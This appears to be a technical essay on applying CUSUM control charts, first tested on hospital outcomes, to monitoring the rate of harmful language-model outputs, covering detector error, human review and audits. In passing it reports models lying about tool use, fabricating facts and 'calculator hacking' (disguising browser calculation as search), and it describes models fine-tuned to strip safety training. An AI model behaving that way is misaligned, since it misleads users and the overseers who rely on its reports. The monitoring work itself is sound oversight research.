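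| What the operator charts | Human reviews per million outputs | Mean delay after a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Raw flags | none | 27 million |
| Flags that one reviewer confirms (1% wrongly confirmed) | 1,009 | 2.4 million |
| Flags that one reviewer confirms (0.1% wrongly confirmed) | 1,009 | 1.5 million |
| Flags that two reviewers in turn confirm (1% wrongly confirmed by each) | 1,028 | 1.5 million |

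A third opinion adds little work because it covers only the 19 or so outputs per million that the first reviewer confirmed. It lowers the combined sensitivity to 81%, but the gain from removing false confirmations is much larger than this loss.

The calculation holds only if the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the detector's. Running the same classifier again usually gives the same answer, so it adds little. Another language model or a tired person may be misled by the same things as the detector, such as a violent scene in a novel. The operator therefore has to measure the reviewer's error rate on harmless outputs that the detector has flagged, which are harder to judge than ordinary ones. If the reviewer wrongly confirms 3% of these, the delay is 3.9 million outputs instead of 2.4 million.

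A second review of flagged outputs is feasible only if the first detector produces few false positives. At a false-positive rate of 5%, reviewers would have to read 50,000 flagged outputs per million to find at most ten harmful ones.

Review also reduces the effect of drift in the false-positive rate. When that rate rises by 10%, raw flags go up by almost 10%, but confirmed events go up by about 5% with the less accurate reviewer and 1% with the more accurate one. Review does not correct for a fall in the detector's sensitivity, because the reviewer never sees the events the detector missed.

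### Auditing what the detector passed

Checking a random sample of unflagged outputs is a poor way to find missed events at these rates. With 90% sensitivity, the detector misses one harmful output per million, so an audit of 10,000 unflagged outputs would have a 1% chance of containing one. If an audit of 300,000 found none, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the detector misses fewer than one harmful output per 100,000. Since the detector catches 0.9 per 100,000, its sensitivity could still be as low as 47%.

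An operator can find missed outputs with fewer checks by sampling where misses are more likely. If half of the missed outputs have scores in the top 1% of those the detector passed, an operator who samples from that 1% will find a missed output about every 20,000 checks instead of every million. A small random sample of the rest is still useful, because a new kind of harmful output may get a very low score. But that sample would probably reveal the new kind only if it had become much more common than 1 in 100,000.

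### Charting scores instead of flags

A flag treats a borderline output and a blatant one as equal evidence. If the detector produces a score, the operator can convert it into c, the probability at the baseline rate that an output with that score is harmful. For a rise by a factor of R, the output's contribution to the CUSUM is then

W ≈ ln(1 + (R − 1) × (c − p0))

When the chart is designed to detect a doubling of the rate, an output that is almost certainly harmful adds 0.69 to the CUSUM. An output with a 50% chance of being harmful adds 0.41, and an ordinary flag from the original detector, with a 0.9% chance, adds 0.009.

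The gain depends on how well the highest scores separate harmful outputs from harmless ones. Suppose the detector flags 0.9 harmful and 100 harmless outputs per 100,000, and the top-scoring flags include 0.6 of each. Treating the top-scoring flags and the rest as two separate grades raises the evidence from 1% to 34% of the ideal and cuts the delay from 27 million outputs to 2.9 million, without any human review. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the top grade, so charting only that grade would work almost as well.

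Getting c right is difficult because classifiers often give scores that look like probabilities but aren't. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, trained a neural network to tell pictures of vehicles from animals and compared its scores with the true labels for 10,000 images. According to their fitted correction, a score of 99% meant only about a 66% chance that the picture showed a vehicle. They had thousands of examples of each kind. An operator with ten or twenty confirmed harmful outputs can't estimate c accurately for the highest scores, where it matters most, so scores are more useful for deciding which outputs to review first.

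### A second chart for the detector

The main chart can't distinguish drift in the detector from a real rise in the event rate, so the operator needs separate evidence about the detector. Franck and colleagues built a CUSUM for this purpose. Each observation consists of a predicted probability and the true outcome. Its score is the log-likelihood ratio between the hypothesis that the prediction is correct and the hypothesis that the true log-odds differ from the predicted log-odds by a shift or scaling chosen in advance. The designer runs a new simulation at each step to set the alarm limit, so that the chance of a false alarm stays constant.

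In their simulations with one observation at a time, the chart gave a false alarm about every 234 observations and detected a doubling of the odds after 37. They also retrained the image classifier without birds or aeroplanes, then introduced pictures of both after 8,000 other images. With a false-alarm chance of 1 in 100,000 per image, the chart signalled after 47 pictures of the new types.

The chart requires true outcomes, which were available for every picture in the image test. A language model's operator has them only for outputs that people have reviewed. Those outputs are enough for monitoring false positives, because second review already produces a count of rejected flags. By the diffusion formulas, a CUSUM of rejected flags with one false alarm per 100 million outputs would detect a 10% rise in the false-positive rate after about 1.1 million outputs.

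To monitor sensitivity, the operator can regularly test the detector on outputs already known to be harmful and chart its misses. If the detector normally misses 10% and the chart is tuned to a rise to 20%, with one false alarm per 10,000 test outputs, detection takes about 110 test outputs, or just over a day at 100 a day. A random audit of real traffic would need millions of reviews to detect the same fall in sensitivity, because missed harmful outputs would rise only from about one per million to two.

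The test measures sensitivity only to the kinds of harm it contains. A detector could score 90% on it indefinitely while missing every example of a new kind. Similarly, the image classifier might have appeared sound in tests without birds or aeroplanes. The operator can add newly confirmed outputs and those found by audits or user complaints, but should chart the old and new test items separately, because adding harder items to a shared chart would look like a decline in the detector.

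## What the charts have done in hospitals

Deaths and repeat operations are harder to mislabel than a language model's outputs, so labeling errors are less likely to distort a test of the charts in hospitals. Most of the hospital research is on whether a CUSUM signals sooner than simpler charts, and less is on whether its alarms reflect a real deterioration or whether patients end up better off.

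### Speed on clinical data

Neuburger, Walker and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data*, set several charts to give a false alarm about every 10,000 patients and compared their delays. One was the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), a running estimate of the event rate. Each new patient moved it 1% of the way towards 1 if the event occurred, or towards 0 if it didn't. They also gave the p-chart extra rules, such as an alarm after eight successive points above the baseline. These are the mean delays in patients:

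| Change in event rate | Patients between false alarms | p-chart | EWMA | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 14,400 | 1,000 | 990 | 750 |
| 1% to 3% | 14,400 | 600 | 350 | 320 |
| 10% to 15% | 9,800 | 400 | 400 | 330 |
| 10% to 20% | 9,800 | 200 | 170 | 70 |
| 50% to 65% | 8,750 | 200 | 250 | 110 |

The CUSUM was the fastest in every row. The diffusion formulas give much the same delay as the table for the first row, about 750 patients, but the CUSUM's delay in the fourth row looks too low. With a false alarm every 9,800 patients, the formulas give about 108 patients instead of 70. The alarm limit that the paper lists for a 10% baseline would give a delay of about 70, but also a false alarm about every 1,400 patients. A delay of 108 would still be the shortest in that row, by a smaller margin.

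One false alarm per 10,000 patients is a strict standard for a single hospital, equal to one every 28 years at 30 operations a month. Neuburger and colleagues note that a typical English hospital operates on only 25 to 30 patients a year for cancer of the oesophagus or stomach. A p-chart with 200 patients per point would gain a new point only about every seven years, so they see a stronger case for using charts that update with every patient for these operations.

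In *Debate*, Steiner and Woodall (2016) compared the CUSUM with the variable life-adjusted display (VLAD), a popular chart that adds up expected deaths minus actual deaths and never resets. If a surgeon has had six deaths where the risk model predicted ten, the VLAD shows a credit of four deaths, which can hide a later deterioration. The CUSUM can't build up credit because it never falls below zero.

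In one simulation, the expected death rate was 10% and six patients in a row died just before the hundredth. At patient 100, all of the CUSUMs were over their limit, compared with 32% of the VLADs. Each death adds about 0.60 to the CUSUM score, so six raise it from zero to 3.59, above the limit of 3.4. When the death rate was 2% from the start instead of the expected 1%, the VLAD was over its limit in slightly more runs than the CUSUM after 50 patients, but after 200 the CUSUM was over its limit in 32% of runs and the VLAD in 21%.

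The CUSUM and VLAD were only loosely matched on false alarms. Steiner and Woodall set the CUSUM to an in-control ARL of about 1,300 patients, but they took the VLAD results from an earlier paper whose limits were not set to give that ARL. At the expected death rate of 5%, about 3% of each kind of chart were over the limit at patient 200, so the comparison is probably fair at that rate. They did not run the same check at a rate of 1%.

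(None of these simulations needed risk adjustment, but real surgical charts usually replace the single baseline with each patient's predicted risk, so that on a chart tuned to a doubling of the odds a death adds 0.68 if the predicted risk was 1% and 0.29 if it was 50%.)

Inadomi, Singh and colleagues (2020) ranked the CUSUM second among the charts they compared in *Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative*, a study of unnecessary bone scans for men with prostate cancer in Michigan. They simulated a practice with 26 relevant patients a quarter and an unnecessary scan rate of 11.4% instead of 5.9%. They set every chart to have a 10% chance of a false alarm in five years, which corresponds to an in-control ARL of very roughly 4,900 patients.

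| Chart | Mean delay in quarters | The same in patients |
|---|---|---|
| p-chart | 23.0 | 598 |
| Weighted binomial CUSUM | 7.2 | 187 |
| Bernoulli CUSUM | 6.7 | 174 |
| EWMA | 5.5 | 143 |

The p-chart took almost six years to signal. The half-quarter gap between the two CUSUMs is about the delay quarterly batching should add, although Inadomi and colleagues did not find the gap statistically significant.

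The EWMA's lead is less convincing, because the high rate was present from the first simulated patient. Starting at zero is the worst case for a CUSUM, but an EWMA normally starts at the baseline rate, and after a run of good quarters it would be below that rate and take longer to signal. The comparison therefore favours the EWMA, much as early comparisons favoured the Sets method.

Inadomi and colleagues also preferred the EWMA because doctors can read it as a rate, whereas the height of a CUSUM has no obvious meaning. This is a serious practical objection. Neuburger and colleagues cite a review of 1,488 charts used by English hospital boards. Only 6% had any limits to show the role of chance, so even the simplest control charts were rare there.

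Steiner and Woodall suggest displaying the VLAD and running a CUSUM in the background for the alarms. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* (Cordier, Prieur and colleagues, 2024) puts both on one graph. Surgeons see a running total of actual minus expected events. When the CUSUM signals, the graph colours the stretch since the CUSUM was last at zero and shows the number of excess events in it. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues built these charts for 45 surgeons in Lyon, whose patients had a major adverse event after 19.2% of operations.

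### Whether the alarms were true

A chart can only show that the recorded event rate has probably risen. The cause might be worse care, sicker patients or a change in how staff record events. Cordier, Le Thien and colleagues warn in *A time-adjusted control chart for monitoring surgical outcome variations* (2024) that routine hospital data do not fully capture differences between patients, so risk adjustment won't remove every misleading alarm.

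Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, give an unusually complete account of a chart's alarms. The event was a low Apgar score, which is a score below 7 out of 10 for a newborn's condition five minutes after birth. At Southmead Hospital in Bristol, 0.44% of 15,055 births from 2001 to 2004 had a low score. They then ran CUSUMs over the 4,028 births recorded in 2005, as if in real time.

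They kept separate charts for first-time mothers, with a baseline of 0.60%, and other mothers, with a baseline of 0.29%. Both charts were designed to detect a 50% rise in the odds and had a log-likelihood threshold of 1. They chose this low threshold to make the charts more sensitive. It gave in-control ARLs of 1,730 and 3,500 births, and about ten low scores would be expected in each of those runs.

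| Mothers | Births before the alarm | Low scores | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-time | 755 | 7 | 0.93% |
| First-time | 632 | 6 | 0.95% |
| First-time | 579 (no alarm) | 3 | 0.52% |
| Other | 393 | 4 | 1.02% |
| Other | 418 | 4 | 0.96% |
| Other | 1,251 (no alarm) | 3 | 0.24% |

If nothing had changed, the two charts would have given between one and two false alarms over the year, so four alarms are suggestive but not conclusive. The hospital's total is somewhat better evidence, with 27 low scores where the baseline predicted about 18. A total that high would have roughly a 4% chance of occurring without a rise, even allowing for a baseline estimated from only about 66 earlier cases. The rate probably went up in 2005, but nobody investigated the alarms, so we don't know which were true or why.

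After the last alarm on each chart, the rate fell below its baseline. No one had responded to the alarms, because the charts were applied to past data. If the hospital had run the charts live and retrained its staff after each alarm, the retraining would have appeared to work. A chart signals when recent results are unusually bad, so results will often improve after an alarm whatever anyone does. That is a good reason to judge these programmes by randomised trials instead of before-and-after figures.

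There are few published figures on what share of hospital alarms investigation confirms. The nearest evidence comes from a trial on infections after surgery in 29 American community hospitals, which Baker, Ilieş and colleagues (2022) report in *Early recognition and response to increases in surgical site infections*. Epidemiologists reviewed each signal without knowing which hospital it came from. The charts led to 74 formal investigations, compared with 24 from the hospitals' traditional surveillance, although the charts covered only 89,339 of the 237,704 operations.

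*Early Recognition and Response to Increases in Surgical Site Infections* (Baker, Ilieş and colleagues, 2021), an earlier conference abstract on the same trial, reports that 453 of 502 infections examined after chart signals involved at least two departures from a list of ten recommended practices. The investigators therefore found lapses to correct, but this doesn't show that the alarms were true, because such lapses might be just as common among infections that never contributed to an alarm, or among patients who had no infection.

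### Whether patients did better

*Effect of monitoring surgical outcomes using control charts* (Duclos, Chollet and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial in 40 French digestive surgery departments. Half of the departments received control charts for two years, while the rest carried on as usual. The trial compared the two groups' changes in outcomes from 2014–15 to 2017–18, among 155,362 patients. The main outcome was a major adverse event within 30 days, defined as death in hospital, a stay in intensive care, another operation or a severe complication.

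The charts were quarterly p-charts, the slowest kind in the comparisons above, and were one part of a larger programme. In each department, a surgeon and a colleague attended three days of training, put the charts up in the operating room, led team meetings and drew up an improvement plan.

The share of patients with a major adverse event rose from 10.9% to 11.1% in the departments with charts and from 11.0% to 12.0% in the control group. Much of the benefit therefore came from avoiding the larger rise seen in the control group. After adjustment for patients' risk, the odds of a major adverse event changed by a factor of 0.89 relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 0.96), or one event avoided for every 114 patients. For deaths, the factor was 0.84 (0.71 to 0.99).

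The alarms themselves probably did not produce this benefit. Departments had a median of three signals each over the two years, for improvement or deterioration, but recorded an average of 20 changes to their care. Most of those changes can't have been responses to separate signals.

Some of the signals were probably also false. A department with charts for all seven types of operation and all four outcomes had 28 charts, or 224 quarterly points over two years. Even if the counts followed a bell curve, the trial's rules would give one or two false signals among that many points, and deaths were too rare to follow one. On an average chart of deaths, with about 33 operations and half a death per quarter, three deaths in a quarter were enough for a signal, and that would happen by chance about once in 80 quarters.

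Duclos and colleagues acknowledge that attention to quality, rather than the charts themselves, could have improved the outcomes. The nine departments that followed the programme most closely had a larger reduction in major adverse events (0.84, compared with 0.93 in the rest). This fits the idea that effort matters, but the departments weren't randomised to follow it more closely, and well-run ones may have been improving anyway. All 40 departments had volunteered, so less willing ones might benefit less.

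The American infection trial found no benefit. The trial report describes the charts' methods as optimised, and analysts applied them weekly instead of quarterly. Infections followed 0.87% of operations under the charts and 0.79% under traditional surveillance alone. The adjusted ratio was 1.10, with a confidence interval from 0.94 to 1.30, so the data are hard to reconcile with a reduction of more than about 6%.

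The two trials conflict less than they seem to. All the American hospitals kept their existing infection surveillance and expert help with outbreaks throughout, and the charts were introduced for groups of operations at randomly assigned times, so the trial measured only what the charts added. In France, the charts made no clear difference to severe complications, the category that included infections (0.96, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.07). Duclos and colleagues suspect that unreliable diagnosis codes hid an effect on these complications. Infections may also be harder to reduce this way than deaths or stays in intensive care.

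Another possibility is that the French programme succeeded because it gave surgical teams time, training and responsibility for making changes. *Change in Adverse Events After Enrollment*, a meta-analysis of hospitals that joined an American programme for comparing surgical results, is consistent with this. Deep wound infections fell by 39% at centres that took specific measures against infection and by 18% at centres that only received the comparisons. Infections inside the body fell by 40% at the centres that took measures but did not improve at the others. These are before-and-after figures, and centres may have acted because their infection rates were unusually high, so part of the larger fall might have happened anyway.

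The CUSUM's advantage in speed is well established, but neither trial tested whether a faster chart helps patients more than a slower one, so that benefit is still an assumption.

### Moving to rarer events

Event rates in these studies were mostly between about 1% and 20%. Even the lowest, 0.29% for low Apgar scores, is 290 times the rate of 1 in 100,000 in the language model example. The results on detection speed still apply if we measure speed in events. Neuburger and colleagues' CUSUM needed about 15 events to detect a rise from 1% to 2%, and a chart would need about as many to detect a doubling of the lower rate, given the same tolerance for false alarms per event.

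The evidence of benefit is harder to apply to other fields. A surgical team can review 15 deaths with the people who were present and change its own practice the following week. Elsewhere, the person who receives the alarm may have seen none of the events and have no power over their cause. The American hospitals tripled their investigations without reducing infections, so anyone setting up such a chart should decide beforehand who will investigate an alarm and what that person is allowed to change.

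## Applying the charts to harmful outputs of language models

The running example's baseline of 1 harmful output per 100,000 is somewhat below the rates OpenAI has measured for the rarer kinds of harm in ChatGPT. In practice, the time a chart takes to detect a doubling depends on the actual rate, the number of outputs labeled each day, and how far real traffic departs from the chart's assumptions.

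### Published rates

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give the most detailed figures. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and used another model, GPT-5 Thinking, to judge the last output in each. These are their rates per 100,000 outputs for four successive models:

| Kind of harm | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
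|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |

Dishonest behaviour was more common. GPT-5.4 lied about its use of tools in 207 outputs per 100,000 and made up facts in 322.

The lowest rates are the least certain. The whole study had 1.3 million conversations, so a rate of 0.1 per 100,000 can reflect at most one extremist output, and the apparent 20-fold jump between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 could be much smaller or larger. The sample for GPT-5.4 had about 700,000 outputs, so its self-harm rate reflects about 26 cases and has a standard error of about 20%, even if the grader made no mistakes. The sample also excluded business customers, developers using the API, and conversations with attached files, where the rates may differ.

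In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's model. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality. This measures the potential for harm, since the conversations usually didn't show what the user went on to believe or do. Anthropic's figure is also a rate per conversation, and a conversation may contain dozens of outputs, so it can't be compared directly with a rate per output.

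Other published figures describe users rather than the model's outputs. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but these users may have received good answers. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such low figures substantially, and clinicians who judged the model's answers in conversations of this kind agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. If a developer revises its definition of harm halfway through a year, a chart could easily show a rise caused entirely by the revision.

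### From outputs to days

Suppose the language model produces 10 million outputs a day and the operator labels all of them correctly. If the rate is normally 1 harmful output per 100,000, the chart detects a doubling of that rate after 1.23 million outputs on average, or about three hours. But one false alarm per 100 million outputs means one every ten days, which is probably too many if each alarm leads to an investigation.

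If the operator can afford to grade only 10,000 randomly chosen outputs a day, the same chart takes 123 days to detect the doubling and gives a false alarm once in 27 years. That tolerance is needlessly strict. It makes more sense to set the threshold in calendar time, for example at one false alarm a year. The diffusion formulas then give these delays for charts that start at zero, each tuned to the rise in question (the last figure comes from an exact calculation):

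| Outputs labelled per day | Mean delay, doubling | Harmful outputs in all traffic by then | Mean delay, tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million (all) | 5 hours | 43 | 12 minutes |
| 1 million | 1.6 days | 310 | 1.6 hours |
| 100,000 | 10 days | 2,000 | 12 hours |
| 10,000 | 46 days | 9,200 | 3.4 days |

With full labelling, reducing false alarms from one every ten days to one a year adds only about two hours to the delay. With 10,000 labels a day, accepting one false alarm a year instead of one every 27 years cuts the delay from 123 days to 46. The threshold for detecting a doubling is about 13 events in the first row and 3.6 in the last, because a stream with more harmful outputs has more chances of a false alarm in a year.

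Labelling everything at this scale would need an automated grader, whose false positives would lengthen all of these delays. For comparison, 1.3 million conversations over eight months is about 5,400 a day. An operator who graded that many, with perfect labels and one false alarm a year, would take about 30 days to detect a doubling of GPT-5.4's self-harm rate and four days to detect a doubling of its harassment rate.

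At a baseline of 1 in 10 million, the fully labelled stream contains one harmful output a day on average. With the original tolerance of one false alarm per 1,000 expected baseline events, the chart takes about 12 days to detect a doubling of the rate. With 10,000 random labels a day, the operator would see one harmful output every 1,000 days on average, so a chart would be pointless. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the limit of its measurements as about 1 in 200,000 messages.

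### Updates, new kinds of prompt and late reports

The standard model assumes that the rate jumps once, at an unknown time. The developer of a language model knows many of the most likely times, because they are the dates when it releases updates. The hate rate more than tripled between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, halved with GPT-5.2 and then doubled with GPT-5.4.

Because the release date is known, the operator can restart the chart at each release with a headstart, halfway to the threshold. If the release caused the rise, this cuts the average delay in detecting a doubling of the rate from 1.23 million outputs to about 760,000. It also adds about a 5% chance of a false alarm soon after each release. This increase is small with four releases a year, but weekly releases would bring two or three extra false alarms a year. A sequential test of the kind used for new vaccines would also suit a release,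 since both a release and a vaccine's introduction have a known start date.

Choosing a baseline for a new model is harder. Williams and colleagues try to forecast the rate before release by taking the openings of real conversations with the old model, having the new model write the next output, and grading the results. In the 13 cases where the rate of harmful content later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right 12 times, and OpenAI's standard test of difficult prompts got it right 7 times.

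Forecasting the size of the rate is harder. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the chart's assumed baseline is too low by that factor, the chart gives a false alarm every 3.8 million outputs, or about every nine hours at 10 million outputs a day. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2. Such forecasts could help a developer decide whether to release a model, but they are too rough to serve as a chart's baseline. Setting the baseline at a tolerable rate chosen by policy avoids the need for a forecast.

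Rates also change while a single model is deployed. Williams and colleagues found that, for the median category, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than it changed from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. Changes to OpenAI's standing instructions to the model may explain part of this variation. Chance must explain some of it too, because an average week's sample of about 37,000 conversations would contain only one or two self-harm outputs. A CUSUM designed for a constant baseline would signal on any lasting increase, whatever the cause.

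Sometimes the users change rather than the model. Suppose 10% of the language model's traffic concerns relationships and health, with 6 harmful outputs per 100,000, and the rest has 0.44 per 100,000. The overall rate is 1.0. If the personal share grows to 20%, the rate rises to about 1.56, although the model answers each kind of question exactly as before. (Sharma and colleagues did find much higher rates in personal conversations than in technical ones.)

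That alarm is correct if the operator is monitoring the total number of harmful outputs, since users are receiving more of them, but false if the operator wants to know whether the model itself has got worse. To monitor the model itself, the operator can set k separately for each kind of traffic, just as surgical charts adjust for each patient's risk. A personal output then subtracts about 13.5 times as much from the chart as any other output, and growth in personal traffic no longer raises the chart. *WATCH* proposes a more general method for machine-learning systems, which adapts to mild changes in the inputs and raises an alarm when the relation between inputs and correct answers changes or when the inputs become too unfamiliar to adapt to.

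Some harms become known only when a user complains. If complaints take five days on average to arrive, that lag is much longer than the five-hour delay with full labelling. The simplest approach is to chart complaints on the day they arrive. But a news story may prompt many complaints about old outputs, so the operator should also record when the model produced the output behind each complaint.

### Outputs that come in clusters

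When users resend a successful harmful prompt, the outputs are no longer independent. Mousavi and Reynolds, in *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*, calculated what such dependence does to a Bernoulli CUSUM. In their model, the chance of an event depends on whether the previous observation was an event. If the long-run rate is p and the correlation between neighbouring observations is ρ (the Greek letter rho), then

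P(event after a clean observation) = p × (1 − ρ)

P(event after an event) = p + ρ × (1 − p)

If the event rate is 1% and the correlation between successive observations is 0.1, the probability of an event is 0.9% after an observation without one and 10.9% after an observation with one. The overall rate is still 1%, but false alarms become much more frequent. The table shows the mean number of observations between false alarms for charts designed as if the observations were independent.

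| Correlation | Baseline 1%, tuned to 2.5% | Baseline 0.1%, tuned to 0.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,249 | 50,760 |
| 0.05 | 18,465 | 33,857 |
| 0.10 | 12,661 | 24,649 |
| 0.20 | 6,988 | 15,322 |
| 0.50 | 2,271 | 7,226 |

The effect is similar at the language model's baseline. Under the same model of dependence, a correlation of 0.1 shortens the distance between false alarms on the chart tuned to a doubling from 100 million outputs to about 39 million. A correlation of 0.5 shortens it to about 5 million, or half a day's traffic.

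In real traffic, one user's outputs are mixed with everyone else's, so harmful outputs in a cluster are rarely consecutive. This makes little difference to the chart. At 10 million outputs a day, a user who repeats a prompt after one minute does so about 7,000 outputs later, and the chart has fallen by only 0.1 by then.

OpenAI's figures on psychosis and mania suggest that such clusters exist. If each message independently had a 0.01% chance of showing signs of either, and the average user sent 20 messages a week, about 0.2% of users would show signs in a given week. The reported share is 0.07%, so the messages showing signs are probably concentrated among fewer users.

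Raising the threshold would bring the false-alarm rate back down, but Mousavi and Reynolds found a more efficient method. They score each observation by its probability given the previous one. With a baseline of 1%, a design rate of 2.5% and a correlation of 0.2, an event after a clean observation adds 0.92 to the log-likelihood score, but an event right after another adds only 0.06. The second event is weak evidence of a rise because it would be quite likely even without one. When both charts had the same false-alarm rate, this one detected the rise to 2.5% after an average of 510 observations, compared with 626 for an ordinary CUSUM with a higher threshold.

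That chart uses only the previous observation, so it wouldn't detect a cluster interspersed with the traffic of thousands of other users. An operator could apply the scores within each user's own sequence of outputs. A simpler method is to count each user at most once a day and chart the share of users who received a harmful output. But a user with fifty harmful outputs then counts the same as a user with one.

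Grading a small random sample also removes most of the clustering. If the operator grades 1 output in 1,000 and one user produces 50 harmful ones, the chance that two or more of them enter the sample is about 1 in 800. A harmful prompt that spreads to thousands of users can still cause an alarm, but in that case the rate really has risen.

### Proposals and tests so far

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues for monitoring a deployed language model as a process, like a production line. Each interaction gets a score for some property, such as safety or reliability, and an alarm sounds when a statistic calculated from the scores passes a threshold. Xie expects interactions to depend on one another, since users adapt to earlier answers, so the chart would have to look for a change in how each score depends on the past. The article is a position piece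 without data, and Xie doesn't discuss how such a chart would perform at low event rates.

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) tests a method on real models. An auditor sends each prompt to an approved model and to the current one, and a separate program scores both answers for toxicity. A small neural network, trained on the earlier scores, then assigns a number to each answer, and the difference between the two numbers determines how much the auditor wins or loses on an imaginary bet that the models differ. If the network assigns 0.3 to the approved model's answer and 0.1 to the current one's, the auditor's wealth grows by a factor of 1 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 1.2. The wealth is an e-process, so signalling when it reaches 20 times its starting value limits the chance of a false signal to 5%. Reaching that threshold would take 17 such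 gains in a row.

They fine-tuned three models to remove their safety training and compared the results with the originals. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the test detected nearly 80% of even the smallest changes within 2,000 prompts, and often needed only hundreds. When nothing had changed, it signalled less than 5% of the time.

The audit needs so few prompts because every answer gets a toxicity score and the prompts came from a collection made for testing toxicity. If a harm occurs once in 100,000 outputs, 2,000 ordinary prompts would have only a 2% chance of producing a case. The audit is therefore suited to detecting shifts in common behaviour. Richter and colleagues suggest that a regulator could use it to check that a model still behaves as it did when certified. But if the regulator ran a fresh test every month, each with a 5% chance of a false signal, the chance of at least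 one false signal in a year could be as high as 46%.

Schirmer and colleagues also compared their monitors, which stop a single answer or conversation as it goes wrong, with sequential tests that accumulate evidence. A single calibrated threshold performed about as well as the tests and caught failures earlier, after about half of a mathematical solution. The CUSUM is still useful for detecting a rise in the overall rate, because one bad step can justify stopping a conversation but is weak evidence of such a rise. The two methods could be combined by counting each confirmed stop as an event on the chart.

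For harms too rare to chart, it may be better to study the model directly. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) bias text generation towards the rare behaviour and then correct for the bias. If the behaviour is 1,000 times as common in the biased sample, each case counts as a thousandth of a case. They used this method to measure how often a tiny model that writes children's stories produced text that was very hard to read. An operator who could make it work on a large model might estimate a rate of 1 in 10 million for each new version, but would learn nothing about changes in what users ask.

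None of these works reports using a Bernoulli or Poisson CUSUM to monitor the rate of harmful outputs from a deployed model. The closest practice is an OpenAI audit in which Williams and colleagues checked about 700,000 outputs, after GPT-5.4's release, for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had defined beforehand. They found none. They assumed that the audit would detect any kind that appeared at least ten times, which gave a detection limit of about 2.9 per 100,000. A CUSUM can't do this, because someone has to define an event before the chart can count it. But the audit was a single check of a fixed period, so it can't detect a later rise.

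### After an alarm

After an alarm, the operator first checks the labelling, using the separate charts for the detector. If those show no change, the operator can compare the main chart's estimate of when the rise began with the record of updates. The operator can also examine the events since that date to see whether the rise comes from a few users, one type of prompt or all traffic.

The operator can take some actions before finishing this investigation. Xie lists recalibration, a fallback, an audit, human review and the suspension of a feature as possible responses. If the estimated date matches an update, returning to the previous version is probably the best first step, because the operator can reverse it later.

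An alarm can also affect a written safety argument, in which a developer sets out why a model is safe enough to deploy. Suppose the argument says that the model produces about 1 harmful output per 100,000 and that the developer would detect a doubling quickly. The second claim means little unless the developer also states the definition of harm, the grader, the number of outputs labelled each day, the threshold and the expected rate of false alarms. With 10,000 labels a day and one false alarm a year, the chart takes 46 days on average to detect a doubling, so two weeks without an alarm is hardly any evidence that the rate hasn't doubled. Even a long period without an alarm doesn't rule out a 30% rise, which is too small to make the chart climb on average.

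The developer should declare these settings before seeing the results. Williams and colleagues publicly registered their forecasts in advance, so readers could see what changed afterwards. A copying error in one registered baseline gave GPT-5.2's rate of made-up facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 268, which made their own method look better. A CUSUM chart using that mistaken baseline would have set off an alarm almost at once.

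After an alarm, the developer should withdraw the claim about the rate until the investigation is finished, but should not treat the alarm as proof that the rate has risen. With one false alarm and two real doublings of the rate in an average year, a third of the alarms would be false. Xie similarly argues that a signalled change may mean suspending old guarantees about a model and rebuilding them from new data. When rebuilding them, the developer may be tempted to adopt the higher rate as the new baseline, which would stop the alarms without making anyone safer. A fixed limit on the rate in the safety argument prevents this.

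Restoring the claim also requires new evidence. If a fresh sample of 600,000 outputs contains six harmful ones, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2 per 100,000. Collecting that sample would take about an hour and a half if every output were labelled, or two months at 10,000 labels a day.
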